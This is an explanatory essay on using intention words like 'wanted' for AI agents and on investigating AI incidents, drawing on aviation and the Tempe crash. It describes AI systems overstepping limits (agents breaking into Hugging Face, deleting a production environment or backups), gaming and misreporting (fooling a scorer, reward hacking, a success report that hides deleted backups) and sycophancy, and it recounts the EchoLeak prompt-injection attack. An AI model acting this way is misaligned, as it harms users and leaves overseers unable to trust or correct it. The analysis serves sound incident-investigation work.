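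Summerfield and colleagues ask for better methods because they take the risk seriously. The comparison with apes has become less discouraging since they wrote. Researchers can put a model in the same situation a hundred times with one detail changed, and have, which was impossible with Washoe and the swan. The ape projects also collapsed because the apes turned out not to have the reported ability, whereas the agents did break into Hugging Face, and only the description of why they did so is open to this kind of doubt.

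### Objections to the rule

Some readers will take "wanted" to mean that the machine felt a craving. David Roberts, a blogger without a technical background, believed after reading Patel's essay that the agents were sentient, and later resented it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that psychologists distinguish attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, from attributing experience, such as pain and hunger, and that the first doesn't imply the second. But they suggest that grammar alone may encourage the inference. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker.

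Roberts is one reader, and the essay he read contained "felt", "giddy" and "died" as well as "wanted". His reaction is a good reason to avoid the words that fail the rule, but we can't infer from it what he would have concluded from an account that used only "sought" and "believed". Researchers could test this by giving each version to a different group of readers and asking them what the agents could feel.

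Careful wording may also achieve less than its advocates hope. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, proposes that people respond to fluent, responsive language as if it came from a living agent, even when they know it doesn't. If so, the machine's own output will create the impression of a living agent whatever journalists write. Macrine therefore recommends redesigning interfaces instead of educating users. This proposal is still a hypothesis, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues with the companion video suggests that descriptions have some effect too.

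Another worry is that inaccurate words will replace accurate ones. The investigators wrote about agents helping one another to their own detriment, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) turned this into "They sacrificed their own", in its own voice. El Mostrador describes how phrases usually pass from the agents' transcripts into reports, then the press, and eventually courts and laws.

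The rule doesn't allow this step, because each word must be justified separately. Support for "believed the scorer would check" isn't support for "feared the scorer". But readers don't apply the rule as they read, and Freire and colleagues think that once people see a model as a speaker or companion, they bring in social expectations. A writer can make readers less likely to infer further intentions by stating a limit beside the word. For example, "The agents tried to deceive the scorer, but rarely tried to hide from people" leaves less room for a story about a plot against humanity than the first half alone.

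The rule doesn't allow every word that someone has attached a prediction to. An intention word is worth using when it brings together many predictions that would otherwise need a long and unfinished list, as "sought" does. Suppose a journalist says that by "excited" she means that the agents sent more messages per minute. Her prediction is checkable, but "sent more messages per minute" makes the same prediction more plainly. "Civilization" has the same problem. The only checkable thing it adds in Patel's account is that later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, which a writer can say directly.

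"Conspiracy" is a closer case. A reader would expect members of a conspiracy to work together in secret and not inform on one another, and the agents did both. The reader would also expect them to take trouble to keep outsiders from finding out, but the outsiders the agents had in mind were seldom human. A writer could use the word for the agents' joint effort to fool the scorer, but the July records don't contain enough evidence to call it "a conspiracy against OpenAI".

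The rule counts against even a technical term that most researchers now use without thinking. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes an essay in which Seth objected to saying that language models "hallucinate" when they produce falsehoods, because in people a hallucination is mainly a conscious experience. Saying that the model "made up an answer" supports the same predictions, including that the answer will probably change if the user asks again, without suggesting that the model saw anything.

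The predictive value of a word also depends on who reads it. A security engineer who learns that agents could write directory names to a shared cache can work out much of what might follow. Most people can't, but they can predict much more from "left messages for one another". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) attributes the appeal of Patel's version to its being understandable. The predictions are the same for every reader, and an engineer and a newspaper reader could check them against the same transcripts. But a plainer wording that works for one reader may not work for another, so a writer has to apply the rule with particular readers in mind.

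Readers who know only people will also make predictions that an expert wouldn't. "Seven hundred agents decided to join the attack" sounds like 700 independent decisions, so these readers will expect some agents to dissent. But there may be no dissenters, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, working from similar instructions. Patel remarked to Cotra that it was "like one guy, really", and she agreed that the choice of one copy is strong evidence about the others. They also agreed that developers could train AI systems to cooperate with one another far more closely than people ever do.

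### A further rule about readers

We can therefore use the rule to decide whether a word adds anything to a finding, but not to predict how a given audience will interpret the word. We also can't use it to decide whether a machine has feelings or deserves protection, or whether its makers escape blame when "the agents" is the subject of every sentence in an article.

Writing for the public needs a second rule. A writer should use a word that has passed only if readers will draw from it the predictions the evidence supports and few others. She can test this easily by showing a draft to several people who know nothing about the case and asking what they expect the machine to do next, what would stop it and whether it suffered. If they expect a machine that "believed" something false to feel hurt when it learns the truth, she needs to explain the word or replace it.

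The two rules can give different answers for different documents. In a report for engineers who share a definition, "the agent wanted the scorer's code" is short and harmless. In a newspaper, "the agent kept looking for the scorer's code after it had a valid answer" is longer, but readers are less likely to picture a craving, and they learn what made the behaviour strange. Both documents can quote the agents' own words, with a note on what those words seem to have meant.

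Patel wrote that many agents "died trying" to swap the test program, and that their sacrifice allowed the next generation to pass. Rewritten under both rules, the passage might read: "Many runs ended before any agent could get the altered programs to load. Agents based on a newer model later found the notes on the message board, continued the work and succeeded." This version is less stirring, but readers still learn from it that shutting down one group of agents won't end a project if the next group can read its notes.

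## What an aim explains in an accident report and what it leaves out

An accident report is meant to help prevent future accidents. In aviation, an international treaty makes this a rule. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes blame and liability from its purpose (reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*). Under the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, any proceedings about blame must be separate from the investigation.

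Investigators look for causes that somebody can change. Gravity contributes to every plane crash, but nobody can change it. A confusing display is a more useful finding because an engineer can redesign it.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sorts the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest level consists of the events that led directly to the loss, such as an explosion. The middle level consists of the conditions that produced those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who didn't notice a warning. The top level consists of the reasons those conditions existed, which include complacency, pressure to keep production going and poor reporting of problems. The events are usually unique to one accident, but the reasons at the top contribute to many, so Leveson expects the most benefit from correcting those reasons.

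One of her examples is the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery. Alarms and level sensors weren't working, a drum meant to catch escaping liquid was too small, and trailers stood too close to the plant. Managers had also discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. If the company had repaired only the alarms, its staff would still not have reported the next fault.

Leveson also objects to the traditional assumption that accidents happen because some part fails. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. She therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, whether a person or a program, chooses its actions using a model of the process it controls, and feedback keeps the model up to date. Leveson calls the contents of this model the controller's "beliefs", though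 in a program they may be only the values of a few variables. If a program's model shows a full tank as half empty, the program may keep filling it even though every line of code works as written.

### Human error and "the model wanted to"

In 1947 the psychologist Paul Fitts reviewed 460 cases classified as pilot error. In a large share of them, the pilot had confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle. *The New View of Human Error*, from a handbook by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, uses this example to argue that human error should be the starting point of an investigation, not its conclusion. Telling those pilots to be more careful would not have made the two handles easier to tell apart.

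Leveson's earlier book *Engineering a Safer World* explains why investigators so often stop once they find an operator's error. People rarely follow written procedures exactly, because they lack time or have found a better way. This almost never causes trouble, but after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke. Leveson therefore isn't surprised that investigations attribute 70% to 80% of accidents to operators. Following the rules doesn't protect operators either. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of the operators' major mistakes was following the utility's procedures.

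The official report on the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, in Colombia, named four causes, all failings of the crew. One was that the pilots had not gone back to basic radio navigation when the flight computer became confusing and required too much work. The computer removed intermediate points of the route from the display and used different names from those on the printed charts, but the report listed these two features only as "contributory factors". Leveson sees no reason to rank these features below the pilots' confusion, which they helped to cause.

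A US jury later held the airline 75% responsible, the company that supplied the navigation data 17%, and the maker of the computer 8%. Such percentages may decide how much each company pays, but Leveson points out that they don't help engineers prevent another crash.

She recommends asking why it made sense for people to act as they did. To answer, an investigator has to take the intentional stance towards the pilots, working out what they believed and what they were trying to do. The investigator can then ask what gave the pilots a false belief, and may trace it to the display.

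An investigator who stops at "the model wanted to finish the task" can make the same mistake as one who stops at "pilot error". AIhub discusses a machine's "decision" to delete a company's production environment, the live system that its customers use. One person had defined the machine's permissions, another had designed its training and somebody had authorised its deployment. A report that mentioned only the decision would leave out what those people could change.

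Naming a machine's aim in an accident report can be more useful than naming "pilot error", which means only that the pilot should have acted differently and doesn't help predict what she will do on her next flight. If an aim has correctly predicted the machine's behavior in tests where the circumstances were changed, investigators can use it to predict what the machine will do after a repair, including whether it will look for a way around the repair. Whether they need that prediction depends on how well the machine's design already explains the accident.

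### The car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

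| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Driving along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
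| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounded and the car planned to slow down gradually |

The supervisor took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

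Two features of the software explain the wrong predictions. It predicted where an object would go partly from its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. So although the sensors followed the woman for more than five seconds, the software repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. It also assigned goals based on an object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally had the goal of continuing along it, but unknown objects and pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal. The software could still have predicted that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

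The failure to brake also followed from the design. Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist, so when avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second to check the danger or let the supervisor take over. It did not warn her during that second. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the collision, the software then sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

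In Leveson's terms, we could say that the car believed the woman was standing still or moving along the next lane. This is accurate, but engineers would make the same repair without it, because they already know that the software discarded her earlier positions. We could also say that the car wanted a smooth ride more than it wanted to avoid her. If so, we would expect the car to find another way to avoid braking hard once Uber removed the one-second delay. Nobody had a reason to expect this, and Uber reported no such problem after removing the delay, though it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

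Uber also changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions and could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-road. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. Explaining this improvement requires mentioning only the goals that the designers assigned to other road users. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show which of them would have been enough.

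The design of the software doesn't explain why a car with these limitations was on a public road with so little protection. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Assuming its sensors worked perfectly, Volvo's system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

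The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react. But it also found that people are very poor at watching for the failures of an automated system, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had reduced the number of supervisors in each car from two to one about five months earlier. It had cameras pointing at the supervisors but rarely checked the recordings. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its training prepared supervisors for people crossing mid-road, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but its software did not include crossing mid-road among the goals it could assign to pedestrians.

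The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. This ranking resembles the one Leveson criticised in the Cali report. The recommendations are better than the ranking because all six went to organisations that could change how companies test such cars: the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle regulators and Uber.

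### When a repair depends on a belief or an aim

A language model's design can also be enough to explain what it does. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, someone had changed the model's standing instructions to require a specific answer on a political topic. The changed instructions predict the behaviour at least as well as saying that Grok wanted to discuss South Africa, and they also show how to stop it.

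*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this example and also describes a case where the design doesn't fully explain what happened. Researchers found that an attacker could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending its user an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. The surrounding program had failed to filter out the instructions, but that doesn't explain why the model obeyed them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or may have recognised the attacker's commands as malicious and complied anyway.

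These two explanations call for different repairs. If the model mistook the commands for the user's, reliably labelling the email as an outsider's text should make it ignore them. If it recognised that they came from an outsider and complied anyway, the label should make little difference, and the developers would need to train it to refuse. An investigator could test this by running the attack with and without the label. Microsoft could also have stopped the assistant from sending data to outsiders, which would help in either case but might block some of its ordinary work.

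Anthropic made a similar comparison when it reran its own incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a notice about permission but not to evidence that its target was real, so assuming the model had a false belief about permission predicted which kind of warning would work.

An aim learned in training makes it harder to choose a repair, because the machine may react to a barrier by trying another route. When Uber resumed testing after the crash, it left the Volvo's emergency braking on while its own software was driving, and its engineers had no reason to worry that the software would try to disable the braking. But if developers block one website to stop an agent from copying answers, an agent that aims to get a high score without doing the work may find the answers on another site.

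An aim can also suggest where in the training to look for a cause. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Investigators who attributed this to an aim of winning users' approval would expect the model to flatter in new ways if developers banned its most common compliments, and they would examine how training had used feedback from users. But they couldn't tell from the aim alone which change to reverse. OpenAI itself found this hard to establish, writing that several changes, including one to make better use of users' feedback, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

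### Who is responsible for an aim

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that talk of what models want protects the companies that build them. He writes that he often finds it useful to take the intentional stance and ask what a model is trying to do, but he objects to what he calls the radical intentionalist stance, which treats a model's aims as the only explanation worth pursuing. He thinks this makes a model look like a "system from nowhere", as if no one's decisions had produced it.

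According to Salvaggio, the companies benefit because people hold the machine accountable instead of its design, and governments write rules for the product instead of the company. He suggests using the design stance as well, because it shows "where the 'trying' actually came from". He also rejects the opposite extreme, that a model is completely predictable or its words are meaningless. Designers don't control every output, he writes, but they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the model can act.

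The worry is older than language models. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for computer systems, including the habit of using the computer as a scapegoat. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

One reply to Salvaggio is that an aim is a product of training. If an agent looks for ways to fool its scorer because training rewarded it for doing so, then attributing that aim to the agent also points to the people who designed the rewards. It can even strengthen the case against them, because an aim that predicts behaviour in new situations makes harm easier to foresee. A company that saw the aim in its tests can't easily claim that the accident was a surprise.

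It would be a mistake to assume that this always happens in practice.

Investigators often lack the evidence about training that they need to trace an aim to its origin. The records of the July attack, for example, couldn't show how training had produced the agents' motives. A report can therefore attribute an aim correctly and still leave the developers' decisions unexamined, which is what Salvaggio fears. But his description of the industry is too sweeping, since Anthropic tried to find out where such behaviour comes from by testing a model it had trained to be more prone to cheat.

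Blame can also fall on the person nearest to the machine instead of on its designers. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilot and cruise control and found that responsibility stayed with people even as automation took over more of their work. The Tempe supervisor fits this pattern, and avoiding intention words for machines would not have protected her. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, although Uber had designed the software to depend on her.

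Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and that legal intent has never simply described what goes on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested he was serious. Criminal courts usually infer intent from circumstances, and they convict corporations, which have no minds.

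Gervais and Nay want courts to treat some conduct by AI systems as intentional for particular legal purposes, while holding identifiable people or companies responsible for it. US law already does something like this for contracts made by software. If a shop's purchasing program orders goods that no employee looked at, the decision to use the program counts as the intent required for the contract. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI systems because they think this approach makes it unnecessary.

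Their proposal shows that people can speak of a machine's intentions without excusing its makers. It also shows why an accident report shouldn't use "intended" in the legal sense. A court may attribute intent to a company for a contract that nobody there foresaw, but that doesn't help predict what the software will do next. An investigator may establish that an agent had an aim without showing that anybody broke the law. Under US law, nobody may use an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages from the accident, which makes it easier to keep the agent's aim separate from legal responsibility.

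### Records for investigating an agent

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for finding the causes of incidents that involve AI agents. It has three groups of factors, which often combine in one incident.

| Factors | What they include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, the surrounding program | The program doesn't pass on all the error messages, so the agent fails to fix a bug |
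| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available | A limit on requests stops a support agent from reading a customer's order history, so it gives generic advice |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | An agent building a payment page doesn't recognise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly |

The cognitive errors are meant to classify behaviour and suggest hypotheses, without implying that an agent thinks as a person does. These errors come immediately before the incident, but system and contextual factors give rise to them. An investigator who finds that an agent misunderstood something therefore still has to ask what led to the misunderstanding.

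The framework has no separate category for learned aims. Ezell and colleagues count it as a cognitive error when an agent manipulates a user into buying a product instead of finding one that meets the user's needs. But such an agent may be noticing, planning and acting very well. Improving its abilities would make misunderstandings rarer but manipulation more effective. A report should therefore state whether the investigators think the agent tried to do the intended task and failed, or successfully pursued a different aim.

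To tell these apart, investigators need records that the public rarely sees. Incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which usually leave out an agent's chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the model and system, settings that would help someone repeat the run, a description of the tools, and whatever parts of the activity log aren't sensitive. Developers should keep the rest for investigators who ask for it:

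- complete logs of what went into and came out of the model and every other component
- a history of changes to the training and the surrounding program
- what each tool contained before, during and after the agent used it, and how the agent got access

Ezell and colleagues also want developers to be able to give investigators access to the same version of the model in serious cases, so that they can rerun it. Nobody could do this in the July investigation because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. Keeping complete logs costs money and threatens users' privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest storing them for a limited period, or longer when an incident needs more investigation.

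### One sentence rewritten as five entries

Suppose an agent maintaining an online shop's database deletes the backups. The first account of the incident reads: "The agent panicked when the upgrade failed and wiped the backups to hide its mistake." "Panicked" adds no testable prediction. The rest of the sentence combines an observation, that the agent wiped the backups after the upgrade failed, with a guess that its aim was to hide its mistake. The sentence also leaves out everyone who trained the agent or gave it access. An investigator could replace the account with five entries.

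1. **Observed behaviour.** At 02:10 the upgrade stopped because the disk was full. At 02:14 the agent deleted 41 backup files and restarted the upgrade, which finished at 02:31. Its final message reported success and did not mention the backups.

2. **Attributed aim, confidence and rivals.** The agent aimed to finish the upgrade and gave little weight to keeping the backups. Confidence is high for the first part and moderate for the second. The rivals are that it wanted to hide the failed attempt, that it falsely believed other copies existed, and that it had a fixed habit of deleting old files whenever a disk was full.

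3. **Evidence.** Investigators restarted the agent from 02:10, 50 times under each of five conditions.

| Change | Reruns in which the agent deleted backups |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| A note stating that these are the only copies | 42 |
| A message showing that the operator already knows about the failure | 45 |
| An empty second disk that the upgrade can use | 3 |
| A lock on the backups | 0, but it deleted customers' photos in 29 |

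If the agent had deleted files because it believed there were other copies, the note should have stopped it. If it had wanted to hide the failure, it would have had no reason to delete anything once the operator knew. If the deletions had been a habit triggered by a full disk, they should have continued when the second disk was available, because the first was still full. When investigators asked the agent to list the files it had deleted, it listed them all.

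4. **Training and design causes.** The developer's records show that training rewarded finished upgrades and that the grader did not check whether other files survived. This probably encouraged the aim, but nobody has tested it by training a copy with a different grader. The shop kept its backups on the same disk as the database and gave the agent permission to delete them. Nobody reviewed the permissions when the agent took over from a human administrator.

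5. **The repair that each explanation implies.** The entry covers the rivals too, so that readers can see what would change if the attribution turned out to be wrong.

| Explanation or cause | Repair | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| It aimed to finish and gave other files little weight | Require approval for every deletion; train with a grader that penalises lost files | Locking only the backups would move the damage to other files |
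| It believed other copies existed | Label the backups as the only copies | Little effect, judging by the reruns |
| It wanted to hide the failure | Send error messages straight to the operator | Little effect on deletions, though the operator would learn of failures sooner |
| It had a habit of clearing full disks | Change the instructions for full disks | Uncertain, because the reruns count against a habit |
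| The agent could reach the backups | Store them where it has no access | Protects the backups whatever the agent was aiming at |
| Nobody reviewed its permissions | Make someone responsible for reviewing them before an agent takes over a job | Could also prevent accidents with other agents |

The shop can move its backups and review the agent's permissions the same day, before anyone has worked out what the agent was aiming at. The developer needs to know the aim to decide how to retrain the model. The developer also needs to warn other customers that locking their backups won't be enough, because their agents may free up space by deleting something else.
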